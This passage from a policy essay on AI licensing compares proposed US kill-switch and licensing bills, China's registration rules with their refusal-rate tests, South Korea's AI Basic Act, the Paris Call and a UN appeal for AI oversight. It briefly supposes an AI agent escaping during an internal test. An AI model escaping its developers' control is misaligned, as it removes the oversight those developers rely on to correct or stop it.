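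Reviews could protect incumbents, because an established company has the testers, lawyers and Washington contacts to get through one and a newcomer may not. Anthropic has proposed a bill, which adds to the suspicion that large developers want rules that suit them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Such a high threshold would spare start-ups as well as Anthropic, so the bill looks more like an attempt to limit regulation than to keep competitors out.

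Proposals usually limit the burden on small developers by setting size thresholds. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it would focus on "the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under a size threshold, a start-up would pay for verification only once it had become large, but a small developer with an equally dangerous model would escape the strictest checks. A licence based on capability would cover that developer but would also burden it most, so legislators cannot fully protect both competition and safety.

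A kill switch cannot stop an open-weight model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers, so approval before release is more valuable for these models than for any others. Requiring approval is also more likely to amount to a ban on them, because the developer cannot promise to monitor users or fix safeguards later. An American licensing requirement would not bind developers in China, such as Moonshot AI. Congress could stop American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed foreign model, but it could not stop a hacker abroad from running it.

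An administration could use the kill switch or a licence to reward friends or punish critics. The Next Web points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. WilmerHale expects Congress to examine companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project. Defenders of a statute can reply that officials already have this power in practice, and that written reasons and court review would make abuse easier to detect. How much those safeguards help depends on the courts, which disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

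The objections about speech and political abuse are strongest against a broad licence with vague criteria, and much weaker against a narrow one that lists particular abilities, sets a short deadline and lets a developer go to court at once. Finding people who can test a frontier model is the harder problem, because a well-written statute does not solve it.

### Registration in China and South Korea's milder law

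China has required something close to a licence since August 2023. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a company must assess the security of any public service able to influence public opinion and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The law calls this a filing, but in practice officials test the service and can refuse to register it, so the company needs their approval before a public launch.

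A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that Chinese regulators look for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Developers must prepare one set of questions that their model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

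By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services, which is evidence that a government can process many applications and that registration need not limit the market to a few incumbents. Chinese developers also remained competitive, especially in open models. But checking answers to prepared questions is much easier than finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The rules exempt research and services that the Chinese public cannot use, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test. China's example also supports the fear of political abuse, since controlling political speech is one of the system's main purposes.

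South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Developers of the most advanced models, trained with at least 10^26 operations, must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Anthropic earned that much in less than ten seconds in the third quarter of 2026. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fines are too small to deter a large developer from ignoring the law, though it may still influence companies that want good relations with the ministry.

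### The Paris Call and the United Nations

A national regulator cannot control a model developed abroad, so some governments have looked for an international agreement. On 9 November 2026 France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to alert each other to serious incidents and to have outsiders test models "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company could decide that outside testing was not appropriate for any of its models and still keep this promise. The text contains no deadlines or common limit on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States or China, where most frontier AI developers are based.

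Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His request does not require governments to negotiate or companies to change what they do. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. The UN Security Council can impose duties on countries without their consent, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.
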